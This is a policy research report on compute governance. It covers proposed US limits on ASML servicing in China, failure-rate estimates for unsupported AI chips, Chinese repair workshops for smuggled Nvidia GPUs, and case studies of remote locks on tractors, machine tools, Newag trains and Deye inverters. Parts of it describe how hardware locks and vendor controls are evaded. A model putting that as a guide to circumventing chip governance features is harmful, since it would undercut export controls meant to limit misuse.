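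The Netherlands accepts some export controls. In 2019, under American pressure, it blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). It now also requires licences to export many immersion machines, including the models that make up most of the Chinese fleet, but it has not generally banned servicing. 芯智讯 reports that the Dutch government planned to work with the European Commission, Germany and France to keep the Act out of the US defence bill and, if that failed, to ask Washington not to enforce the Act. Germany has an interest because the German company Zeiss makes ASML's lenses and mirrors.

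In early December, Congress was still trying to include the Act in the defence bill. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the proposal too broad. He said Congress might leave it out and return to it in 2027 if it could not amend the text in time. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December.

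### How much servicing is at stake

Chinese fabs have imported an estimated 343 immersion machines. About 270 are NXT:1980i models, 28 are newer and about 45 are older. The total is a count of imports based on public data, so it doesn't show how many machines still work. IO+ reports that more than 300 are thought to be running.

In the third quarter of 2026, ASML earned €3.289 billion worldwide from supporting and upgrading machines that customers already owned, two-thirds more than a year earlier. This was 28% of its revenue. The usual estimate for its service revenue from China is $1 billion to $1.5 billion, although IO+ also cites critics who say up to $9 billion of its total sales to China is at risk.

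Estimates of ASML's losses sometimes mix lost sales with lost servicing income. According to IO+, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%. 芯智讯 attributes the same figures to Bank of America and applies them to a ban on both sales and servicing. The second version is more plausible, because ASML's 2025 revenue was €32.7 billion and losing $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service income would reduce it by only about 3–4%. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

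### How quickly unserviced machines would degrade

Supporters of the Act expect a servicing ban to do more damage than a ban on new sales. In *The Lithography Loophole*, an American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) recommend restricting ASML's servicing of immersion machines already in China. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

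Other estimates are shorter. ChinaTalk reports that some unnamed experts expect all the affected machines to be inoperable within a year. IO+ says, without giving a source, that yields would begin to degrade within 12 to 18 months. These estimates conflict, because the first has every machine stopped by the time the second has yields starting to fall. None comes with published measurements of immersion machines running without ASML's support, so they are better read as informed guesses.

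A fab's output could fall a long way before its machines stopped. The number of working chips depends on uptime (the share of time a machine is available) multiplied by yield (the share of chips that work). If uptime fell from 90% to 70% and yield from 60% to 45%, the fab would make about 58% as many working chips as before.

Production of advanced chips would probably suffer first. Chinese fabs make these chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, on immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times, which costs more and lowers the yield. Each extra exposure is another chance for misalignment, so a machine that had drifted too far for AI chips might still be accurate enough for simpler products.

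There are also good reasons to expect a slower decline. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire Chinese engineers for their work in China and often use subcontractors. These people would still be in China after the companies left, and fabs could hire them at higher pay, as ChinaTalk points out. Some specialised work does depend on engineers from abroad, and the supply of parts is a bigger obstacle than labour. ChinaTalk expects that fabs would not stop suddenly, but that advanced chipmaking in China could be crippled for years if their lithography machines did fail.

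### Fouquet's argument about influence

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued against a servicing ban at a Semafor event in November 2026. *光刻机巨头* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports his remarks in translation. Fouquet guaranteed that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, somebody else would immediately service the machines under another brand. He said this had already happened to some of ASML's competitors or peers, and that the fabs kept running without the makers' service.

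He did not name the companies in that account. YMTC fits the description, as do the fabs that make Huawei's chips. Bloomberg found that Huawei's 2023 smartphone used a chip made with ASML machines and tools from two American suppliers. By then, American companies had been barred from supporting China's advanced fabs for about a year. But ASML was still servicing its own machines, so these examples don't show that a fab can keep running without ASML's service.

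Fouquet also said that a maker knows the condition of its machines by servicing them, and that ASML would lose control over them if it left. 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), a post by a Chinese technology outlet, adds the argument that fabs would quickly learn to maintain the machines themselves and would keep that ability even if the policy later changed. The post appears to paraphrase his views, and Guancha's fuller account of the event does not include this argument, so it is unclear how closely the post follows his words.

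The argument is plausible regardless of who made it. A fab that has trained its own technicians and found new parts suppliers has less reason to fear another ban, even if ASML later returns. The fab may also be able to copy what it has learned to repair. Dassen told reporters in October that the Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

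ASML has a financial interest in this conclusion, and supporters of the Act dispute it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would use the machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market anyway. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offers some support for that view. It finds no simple link between export controls and Chinese progress, and notes that China advanced rapidly in solar cells and electric vehicles without American controls to prompt it.

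Much of the disagreement is about timing. If Chinese fabs need five years to replace ASML's support, banning that support could greatly reduce their output of AI chips during that period, even if they became fully independent later. If they need only a few months, the United States would gain little and ASML would lose its access for good. A government that expects the competition in AI to be decided in the next few years has more reason to accept the long-term loss.

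The threat to withdraw service also influences customers only while they still receive it. The House text would let Washington approve some requests and refuse others, so fabs that hoped for approval would have a reason to cooperate. Refusing every request, as in the Senate text, would give up that influence but affect production sooner.

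## How do AI chips fare without their maker's support?

AI chips can run for years without their maker's support. They have few moving parts and need much less upkeep than lithography machines, so a fleet that loses vendor support shrinks slowly as chips fail. Independent workshops in China already repair Nvidia chips that the company can't legally service there. Operators without vendor support still lose warranty replacements, official parts and engineering help, and these losses matter most in the largest clusters.

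None of these chips is known to have needed an operating licence, so they show how long the hardware lasts after the vendor relationship breaks down when no governance feature stops it.

### Chips that Nvidia can't service

Smugglers brought many of these chips into China. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites a *Financial Times* investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

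More recent reports involve Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Haslam (2026), in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*, linked whole racks of them to a Chinese data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* describes a similar discovery at one of the country's largest telecoms companies.

Other owners bought their chips lawfully before the rules changed, which can happen abruptly. According to a timeline by Burke and Benson of GamersNexus, a hardware news outlet, the US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with earlier rules. By July, the government had let sales resume. A government can also exempt support from a ban. When the US restricted the A100 in 2022, it gave Nvidia until March 2023 to make the exports needed to support American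 customers of that chip.

### The repair workshops

The most detailed account of unofficial repair is BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story. Around a dozen small companies were repairing banned Nvidia chips by July 2025, according to two of them in Shenzhen. Those two mostly repaired H100s, but also A100s and other models. Buying, selling and repairing the chips is legal in China, but the sources stayed anonymous to avoid attention from the US or Chinese government.

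One of the firms had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started repairing AI chips in late 2024. Its owners set up a separate company for AI chips, which repaired up to 500 a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, depending on the fault. The other firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of each chip's original price.

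The workshops test software, repair fans, diagnose and fix faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. Some of the chips had been running around the clock for years, and industry sources said failures were increasing. They estimated that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair.

GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent shops that salvage components from the dead boards of banned GPUs and rebuild cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions.

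This trade could make the tamper evidence that CNAS and Ansari recommend harder to interpret. An inspector who gained access to the chips years later might find that many had opened casings and resoldered parts, and would have to work out which owners had only fixed a fault.

### What an operator loses and keeps

Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a faulty GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years. An operator that Nvidia can't serve has to pay for a repair or find another chip. It also loses access to official spare parts and to Nvidia engineers who can help with hard-to-trace faults.

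Some of these faults are very hard to trace. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a training job at Meta in which numerical errors, including wrong results that raised no alarm, caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, but the investigations took between several hours and several days. Meta built its own diagnostic tools to help. A smaller operator without such tools or Nvidia's help might train on faulty chips for weeks before noticing.

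The operator may also lose access to firmware fixes. In the same job, a firmware bug caused a growing number of storage drives to stop accepting new data.

The chips keep working, and so does the software already on them, except for products that check a licence, such as Nvidia's virtual-GPU software. Nvidia offers its drivers and CUDA on a public website, and much other AI software is free and open source. Export rules may limit who can lawfully use Nvidia's downloads, but the company can't easily tell which downloaders own smuggled chips. If Nvidia added a governance feature to a public driver, the owner of a smuggled chip could keep using the old version.

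### How quickly a fleet shrinks

Meta's records allow a rough estimate of how many chips would survive without any repairs. Salpekar and colleagues give figures for a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Of the 678 interruptions they classified, 214 came from the GPUs' memory, computing circuits or other parts. If each server held eight GPUs, the usual number, the yearly rate of faults per GPU was:

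**(2.3 ÷ 1,000) × 365 × (214 ÷ 678) ÷ 8 = 0.033, or 3.3%**

Suppose that every fault kills a chip, nobody repairs it and the yearly failure rate, r, stays the same. Then:

**share still working after t years = (1 − r)<sup>t</sup>**

At 3.3% a year, 90% of the chips still work after three years.

Other figures imply faster losses. Salpekar and colleagues also report that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes. If the mix of causes is the same, that comes to about 9% of GPUs a year. Older figures, which Meta published in 2024, show 148 GPU faults among 16,384 GPUs during 54 days of training Llama 3, or about 6% a year.

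The highest figure comes from IBM. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, IBM reported that 2–5% of its hardware failed each month and that many failures required repairs by the vendor. The percentage could refer to chips or to whole servers, and the table assumes chips, which is the harsher reading.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly failure rate | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
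|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 3.3% | 97% | 90% | 85% |
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | 6% | 94% | 83% | 73% |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 9% | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| IBM, 2% of chips a month | 22% | 78% | 48% | 30% |
| IBM, 5% of chips a month | 46% | 54% | 16% | 5% |

If IBM's figure refers to servers, and each failure disables one of eight GPUs, the rate is 3–7.5% per GPU per year. This reading is more plausible because the rate is close to Meta's range.

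These estimates may be too pessimistic, because many faults, including some in memory, don't permanently disable a chip. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the figure was 73%. Both figures include failures unrelated to the GPUs, so they can't simply be subtracted from the rates in the table.

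There are also reasons to expect faster losses. Meta's figures don't show how the failure rate changes as chips age, whereas the Chinese industry sources were describing chips that had been used heavily for years. If the time before a chip needs repair is evenly spread between two and five years, a third of chips fail within three years and all fail within five. Without repairs, then, plausibly between two-thirds and nine-tenths of chips would still work after three years.

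An operator also has to be able to move chips between servers. If 3.3% of GPUs fail each year, only 45% of eight-GPU servers would still have all their GPUs working after three years. But 90% of the GPUs would still work, and a workshop could put nearly all of them back into full servers by combining the good GPUs from damaged ones.

### Repairs and spare chips

The two Shenzhen firms could together repair up to 8,400 chips a year. If they could fix every fault, that would be enough for a fleet of about 250,000 chips at a 3.3% annual failure rate, or 93,000 at 9%. If each chip needed a repair every two to five years, they could support only about 17,000 to 42,000 chips.

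Some faults may be too difficult to repair without the maker's help. An H100's memory sits in the same package as the processor, which makes it much harder to replace than memory chips soldered onto a board. The evidence on how often this memory fails is mixed. Memory faults were the largest single cause of interruptions in Meta's job, at 155 of 678. But *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) found that memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware, measured by the average time between errors. The data covered two and a half years on Delta, a supercomputer with A100s and H100s among its GPUs.

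Operators can stock spare chips instead of repairing failed ones. To have 10,000 working chips after three years, an operator would need to start with about 11,100 if 3.3% fail each year, or 13,300 if 9% do. Operators with normal support need spares too. Cui projects that larger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cope with GPU failures.

### Failed chips and expired licences

Lapsed licences would stop a fleet far sooner than hardware failures. In a fleet of 10,000 chips, about six would fail in the first week at an annual failure rate of 3.3%, and about 17 at 9%. If the chips had 7-day licences and renewals ended, all 10,000 would stop within a week. With 90-day licences they would stop within three months, whereas failures at 9% a year would take more than seven years to halve the fleet. Repair workshops could not prevent the shutdown, because they can't sign new licences.

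### Nvidia's claim that smuggled data centres don't work

Nvidia maintains that its chips are of little use without its support. A spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and technical support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same argument at its shareholder meeting in June 2026. According to FTV News (2026), a Taiwanese broadcaster, he said that advanced data centres need trusted hardware, software, networking and continuing support, and that trying to "cobble together" a data centre from smuggled products was "a dead end". Stan (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*, reported that he also said smugglers can't get repairs from Nvidia.

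The economic part of the claim fits poorly with the prices that BNN Bloomberg reported. If a repair costs 10% of a chip's original price and each chip needs one every two to five years, repairs cost 2–5% of the purchase price per year. Chinese buyers were paying more than 3 million yuan (about $420,000) for a server with eight B200 chips, even though Nvidia could not legally repair it, so they presumably expected it to work long enough to justify the price.

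The technical part is more convincing for very large clusters. When one GPU fails, a conventional training job stops on all of them. On 100,000 GPUs, a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes would leave only 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80% with new software that lets most of the cluster continue while the failed part restarts. But at the same failure rate per GPU, the 2,048 GPUs DeepSeek used to train V3 would have a failure only about every 15 hours, and ten-minute recoveries would take up about 1% of the time.

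Meta's own engineers wrote that software, so a skilled operator can solve some of these problems without the vendor. But few companies have comparable staff, and Meta can still ask Nvidia for help with faulty hardware.

Nvidia's argument may also be stronger for its newest products. A Blackwell rack can link 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled unit, which is harder to maintain than a server with eight. The workshops' experience with H100s is weak evidence of whether they could keep such racks running, and there are no public figures on how reliably any smuggled data centre works.

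Nvidia has an interest in claiming that smuggled chips are useless, because that would weaken the case for requiring tracking, which it has resisted. Its account of smuggling has also changed. According to Transformer, Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. He had dropped that position by his Senate hearing in December 2026.

*Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony for that hearing, pointed to Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect smuggling and said that no company could stop smuggling alone. Detection would matter much less if smuggled chips were unusable without support. The available evidence suggests that unsupported chips cost more to run and are harder to use in very large clusters, but that most keep working for years.

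## What happened to remotely locked equipment that was seized, moved or sanctioned?

Remote locks have stopped farm machinery and solar equipment after relations with the vendor broke down, but little is known about how long most of the locks remained effective. In the best-documented case of a lock being defeated, three specialists got a fleet of Polish trains running again after two months. Russia's Western-built airliners had no remote lock, and most still appear to be flying more than four years after their makers withdrew support.

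### The John Deere machines from Melitopol

Modern John Deere tractors and combine harvesters report their position by satellite, and the company can control some of their functions wirelessly. Russian forces occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in early March 2022 and emptied the local Deere dealership, Agrotek, over the following weeks. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a May 2022 CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, put the loss at 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. Some went to a nearby village and others more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where satellite tracking located them in the village of Zakhan Yurt.

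When the thieves tried to start the harvesters in Chechnya, they found that somebody had locked the machines remotely. CNN's source said the harvesters seemed to be standing idle at a farm near Grozny. The thieves had apparently found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock. If that failed, the thieves could still sell the harvesters for parts.

No later report appears to have established whether the consultants succeeded, so the case is evidence about the first few weeks only.

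Even that evidence is thin, since the account of the lock comes from one person in Melitopol, whom CNN did not name for safety reasons. The German broadcaster DW and the trade magazine Farm Equipment relied on CNN's report. Farm Equipment credited the dealer with locking the machines, but The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* notes that the reports do not identify who locked them.

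If the account is right, the thieves left the machines connected long enough to receive a command. Petrie objects to off commands because a thief can keep a machine from receiving one. The Melitopol soldiers may not have known about the lock, but a government that seized a data centre would probably know about any governance feature in its chips, because the rules requiring it would be public. It would also have more to gain, since $5 million would have bought only about a dozen servers with eight B200 chips each at the prices Chinese buyers paid in 2025.

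### Machine tools that stop when someone moves them

Computer-controlled machine tools cut metal to fine tolerances. The same machine can make parts for cars or weapons, so exporters have to check who will use it and where. To stop buyers from passing machines on, some makers fit a relocation detector, which locks the machine if somebody moves it.

Marubeni Citizen-Cincom was fitting detectors to exported machines in 2001, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs*. The Japanese maker Mazak later adopted a similar system. American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* reports that a relocated Mazak will not run until the company supplies a unique pass code. The German-Japanese maker DMG Mori says on its *Export control* page that all its machines carry satellite-based detectors to prevent military use after an unauthorised sale or a bankruptcy.

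These locks respond to movement rather than loss of contact, so a machine that stays in place keeps working even if sanctions bar its maker from serving the factory. If someone seizes the machine and takes it away, it stops without a command. Petrie's embedded blocks would have a similar effect on AI chips, since they lose their allowance when unplugged.

An honest owner who moves a machine also depends on its maker. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* relays a complaint from someone who owned a Mori Seiki milling machine outright but could not restart it after a move without the manufacturer's code. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) advises owners to contact the supplier before a move or resale, or the manufacturer if they can't reach the supplier. It reproduces a notice warning that strong vibration can also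 trigger the lock. If the manufacturer closed without handing over its codes, a relocated machine might never run again.

Russia should be a good test of these detectors, since its arms industry depends on foreign machine tools and many makers have left the country. *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, describes foreign machines and controllers still at work in Russian weapons plants. *War Machine* (2024), from C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that brokers in third countries were still supplying machine tools to Russian defence contractors.

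No public account shows what happened to the relocation detectors in these machines. Some machines may have stood in the same factory since before 2022, so nothing would have triggered their locks. Others may never have had detectors. Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* quotes a C4ADS analyst who said that Russia was buying Western-made machines delivered to Chinese factories decades earlier. Buyers could also have obtained codes under false pretences, or somebody could have defeated the locks. The presence of foreign machines in Russian arms plants doesn't show which explanation is correct.

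According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Machines from German company apparently still traded in Russia*, the Russian state took control of DMG Mori's factory in Ulyanovsk, and the company acknowledged in its annual report, published in early 2024, that it had lost control of its Russian subsidiary. An internal investigation had already found that local employees sold 122 Russian-made machines without permission. DMG Mori said it could identify three buyers, all from the civilian sector. It is unclear whether these machines had working detectors. A chip vendor with a local office that could issue licences would face a similar risk if the host government took over the office.

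The makers' documents are good evidence of how the detectors are supposed to work. The evidence from Russia concerns supply routes and machines in use, so it is almost no help in judging whether the locks worked.

### Western aircraft in Russia

Russian airlines flew mostly Western aircraft when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counts 1,290 civilian aircraft in use at the time. About 70% were foreign-made, and they carried 95% of the country's air traffic. The Western aircraft had no known remote lock, but they needed certified spare parts, engine overhauls, maintenance manuals and software updates from Western companies.

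Sanctions ended the supply of aircraft and parts to Russia, and Boeing and Airbus stopped technical support. Foreign leasing companies demanded the return of more than 500 jets, worth well over $10 billion, according to DW's *Sanctions*. They recovered 77. In March, Russia passed a law that let its airlines register the remaining aircraft domestically and keep flying them. Aviation expert Vadim Lukashevich told DW that this "effectively meant we have stolen the planes".

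The aircraft kept flying within Russia, but most international routes closed to them. Even China and Turkey refused to admit aircraft with two registrations. By July 2022, airlines had reportedly begun to strip stored planes for parts, according to *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia’s Commercial Aviation*, an analysis by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman.

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) estimated that this stripping had involved 25–30% of the country's aircraft, but noted that no precise data existed. An analyst told the outlet that it slowed in 2023 as airlines found more parts through unofficial importers: "As long as there's money, there's supply." The government had also allowed off-brand parts, and the aviation regulator, Rosaviatsia, repeatedly lowered its safety standards to keep planes in service.

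The fleet shrank much less than it might have:

| Date | Aircraft | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 1,290 | Civilian aircraft in use |
| Early 2025 | 1,138 | Airlines' planes, after 58 withdrawals in 2024 |
| Late 2025 | 1,135, of which 1,088 airworthy | Commercial airlines' planes |
| June 2026 | 673, of which 130 not flying | The 11 largest airlines only |

The Odessa Journal's *Russian airlines have lost nearly 60 aircraft* reported the early 2025 figures, which came from Rosaviatsia's head, Dmitry Yadrov. If the first three counts cover the same kinds of aircraft, the fleet fell by 155, or 12%, in under four years. The 77 jets that leasing companies recovered at the start account for half of that fall. The remaining decline was less than 2% of the fleet a year, but Russian Life's *Turbulence (and Cannibalization) for Russian Airlines* (2026) reports that airlines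 offset some of the losses by bringing old aircraft back into service.

How many planes can fly matters more than how many the airlines own. The newspaper *Kommersant* found that 130 of the 673 aircraft (19%) at Russia's 11 largest airlines were idle in June 2026, according to HNonline's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026). These airlines carry over 90% of the country's air passengers. The idle share was still about 19% in October, when Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) described it as double the normal rate. Sanctions and their side effects would therefore be keeping about one plane in ten on the ground.

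The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) reports that the state-controlled Aeroflot Group kept most of its planes flying, while nearly 30% of planes at the other large airlines were idle. S7, the biggest private airline, had about 32% of its fleet out of service, mainly because of engine problems on Airbus jets. Airlines with many newer Western aircraft had the most trouble.

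By October 2026, Moscow had asked Vietnam to supply planes with crews and maintenance. A deal would involve Boeing or Airbus jets and could expose Vietnamese airlines to sanctions.

The safety record is harder to interpret. Russian airlines had more than 800 equipment malfunctions that led to cancellations or emergency landings between January and late November 2025, up from just over 200 in the same period of 2024. The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025) attributes this count to Novaya Gazeta Europe, which used a channel that monitors aviation incidents. Better monitoring could explain part of the increase. But the Kyiv Independent's *Russia’s airlines face growing crisis as sanctions strangle aircraft maintenance* also reported 11 engine failures between 1 December 2024 and 20 January 2025, more than twice as many as in the previous two months.

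Foreign-made planes accounted for about 60% of incidents in the first eight months of 2023, a marked deterioration from earlier years, when their share never exceeded 40%. But 60% is still well below their 95% share of traffic before the war. The deadliest crash of 2025, which killed 48 people, involved a Soviet-designed An-24 built in 1976, and investigators thought crew error was the most likely cause.

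Older domestic aircraft also account for most of the losses in the official worst-case forecast. In October 2025, Yadrov warned that Russia could lose 339 planes over five years, of which only 109 were foreign-made.

The long-term evidence is best for aircraft, because airlines, regulators and journalists count planes. However, Rosaviatsia has reason to reassure passengers, and several of the outlets reporting the decline are Ukrainian or run by Russian journalists in exile, so they may have reason to exaggerate the effect of sanctions. *Kommersant*, a Moscow business daily, has less obvious reason to do so.

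### The Newag trains

In 2017, the Polish train manufacturer Newag delivered Impuls passenger trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie (Lower Silesian Railways), a regional operator with 11 of them. After the warranty expired, the operator stopped relying on Newag for service and gave maintenance work to other companies, including an independent workshop called SPS. Newag was still in business and free to help.

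Several trains then refused to move after maintenance. More than half of them were out of service, so the operator had to change its timetable and find replacements, according to RailTarget, a rail news site. Newag attributed the stoppage to a "safety system", but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS faced contractual penalties of several thousand zlotys a day, so it hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security specialists.

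INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports in *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer* that Polish hackers got the trains running again after two months of analysis and concluded that the software contained deliberate locks. Some of these locks stopped a train if it was at a workshop belonging to SPS or certain other companies, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023).

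Dragon Sector reported its findings to the authorities in May 2023, and they became public that December. The competition office opened a case within days, according to Rollingstock World's *Newaggate*. In March 2024, Poland's anti-corruption bureau (CBA) began auditing a contract for another 17 Newag trains to check whether technical features had restricted competition for servicing, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*.

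Newag denies installing any locks. It demanded that the operator withdraw the repaired trains, saying they might be unsafe. 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked* described this as a claim Newag could not substantiate. Newag's *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), the company's account of events, accuses the specialists of infringing its copyright and endangering passengers.

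Newag sued SPS and the specialists for defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). In the copyright case, it sought almost six million zlotys, about €1.4 million. Newag accepts in its statement of claim that Dragon Sector installed no modified software, as Woźniak pointed out in *Newag admits* after the first hearing in August 2024. This weakens Newag's earlier suggestion that the specialists were to blame for the locks.

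No ruling is publicly known. In its 2025 accounts, Newag (2026) lists three court cases decided that year, none involving SPS or Dragon Sector.

The technical findings are more reliable than the evidence in the Deere case. The specialists work under their own names, and Poland's computer emergency response team considered their conclusions trustworthy. An executive at another rail company told a parliamentary meeting that the company had 23 types of vehicle and had seen this problem only in the Newag trains. But most accounts of the specialists' work trace back to the specialists themselves, and no court has decided who installed the locks.

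At least one train remained locked for part of each year. The specialists already understood the lock, but removing it permanently would have required new software, which the authorities would have had to certify before the train could return to public tracks. An operator of seized AI chips would not need comparable safety approval.

### The Deye inverters

A solar inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind homes use. The Chinese manufacturer Deye makes inverters under its own name and supplies the American company Sol-Ark. According to an installers' forum thread, *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, Sol-Ark had exclusive rights to sell Deye's inverters in the United States, but other traders were importing Deye-branded units anyway.

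In November 2024, some Deye solar inverters stopped working and displayed a message telling owners to contact their dealer. The messages referred to exclusivity agreements, according to a statement by EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor of Sol-Ark. Inverters without an internet connection kept running, according to *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, an article on the German technology blog BornCity.

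Sol-Ark blamed Deye and said it had no control over Deye's actions. Deye told *Photovoltaics*, from the German news site heise online, that only "a few inverters" had shown a message, all in the United States, and that it had not controlled them remotely. The sources also disagree about which products stopped. Heise online described them as Sol-Ark inverters, while a correction on BornCity stated that no Sol-Ark-branded inverters were affected.

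Sol-Ark offered owners discounted replacements until the end of 2024. There is no reliable account of how many households accepted or whether Deye's inverters later worked again.

The US Federal Communications Commission has since added foreign-produced inverters to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk, according to a white paper by SunSpec, a solar industry group. SunSpec's summary doesn't connect this decision to Deye.

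There is good evidence that some inverters stopped, because owners shared photographs of the message and both companies responded to it. The evidence about who stopped them and how many stopped is poor, since most of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in the dispute.

### Comparing the cases

The table includes disputed accounts, which the wording indicates.

| Equipment | When the lock acted | Skilled help and reason to pay | What the holder still needed from the vendor | Latest known result |
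|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Deere machines | After the seizure, reportedly by remote command | Thieves reportedly found consultants; machines worth nearly $5 million | Release of the lock | Idle in May 2022 |
| Machine tools | When someone moved the machine | Arms makers probably had both | A code after each move | Foreign tools at work in Russia; fate of the locks unknown |
| Russian aircraft | No known lock | Experienced mechanics and strong demand for flights | Certified parts, overhauls and technical data | About a fifth idle at the largest airlines |
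| Newag trains | After independent servicing; allegedly built into the software | Three specialists; daily penalties | Little, once the trains were unlocked | Most known locks defeated |
| Deye inverters | After sale outside the authorised channel; Deye denies remote control | Little sign of either among households | Release of the lock, or a replacement | Unknown after 2024 |

A lock that is already in place has an advantage over one that waits for a command, because it works even when the machine can't be reached. The Deere machines had to be reachable to be disabled, and owners of Deye inverters who stayed offline avoided the shutdown. ASML's reported ability to disable machines in Taiwan may have the same weakness. Relocation detectors don't have this weakness, and operating licences for AI chips wouldn't either.

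The Newag locks were in place beforehand, but they lasted only two months after SPS sought outside help, when the trains were about five years old. Console locks can look similarly durable when measured from the first sale, even if few people tried to defeat them in the early years. For seized AI chips, the time from the start of a well-funded attempt is more relevant. The two-month figure is a single result from a product whose lock may not have been built to resist experts, so a hardened chip could last much longer.

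The incentive to pay for a specialist matters as much as the specialist's skill. SPS was losing money every day, and its contract covered a whole fleet. A household with one dead inverter would probably spend less by replacing it than by hiring a specialist. A holder of thousands of AI chips would be in a stronger position than SPS or the household, because it could spread the cost of one investigation across all of its chips.

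Russia's dependence on aircraft vendors raised costs and grounded planes even without a lock, but it left Russia time to find brokers, strip other aircraft for parts and relax its rules. Thousands of the same Boeing and Airbus models fly elsewhere, so parts are available to anyone who can get them into Russia. China's immersion lithography machines have a much smaller supply of parts outside ASML's control. AI chips are closer to aircraft in this respect, because many identical chips exist and workshops already salvage components from broken ones.

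Airlines also have to ground some planes that could still take off, because a failure might kill everyone on board. A faulty AI chip can ruin a calculation, but its operator can test it and restart the job. The share of Russian aircraft that are idle may therefore overstate how much computing power a fleet of AI chips would lose from a similar lack of support.

An AI chip would most resemble the Newag trains once someone defeated its lock. It would need little else from the vendor to keep working, so the holder would recover nearly all its value at once.

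Public cases probably give a distorted picture of how often locks hold. A Ukrainian source had good reason to publicise the thieves' failure in Chechnya, and Dragon Sector presented its success at a conference. An arms factory that had unlocked a machine tool would have no reason to announce it, and neither would a vendor whose lock had failed.

The locks also often stopped people who had paid for their equipment, including the owner of the Mori Seiki machine, the Polish rail operator and the households with Deye inverters. Only the John Deere machines were plainly held by thieves, and that case has the least evidence about what happened next.

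## What happened to licensed products when the supplier left or shut its servers?

When a supplier leaves or shuts its servers, a licensed product usually keeps working for as long as it can check its own licence. Problems start when the customer needs something new from the supplier, such as a renewed licence, a key for a replacement computer or an update. Products that must contact the supplier's server every time they run will stop working immediately.

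Software is the closest public parallel to an operating licence that nobody will renew, because sanctions and closures have cut many customers off from their suppliers. What happened to those customers had more to do with how often the product depended on its supplier than with whether they had paid for permanent use.

### Adobe's notice to Venezuela

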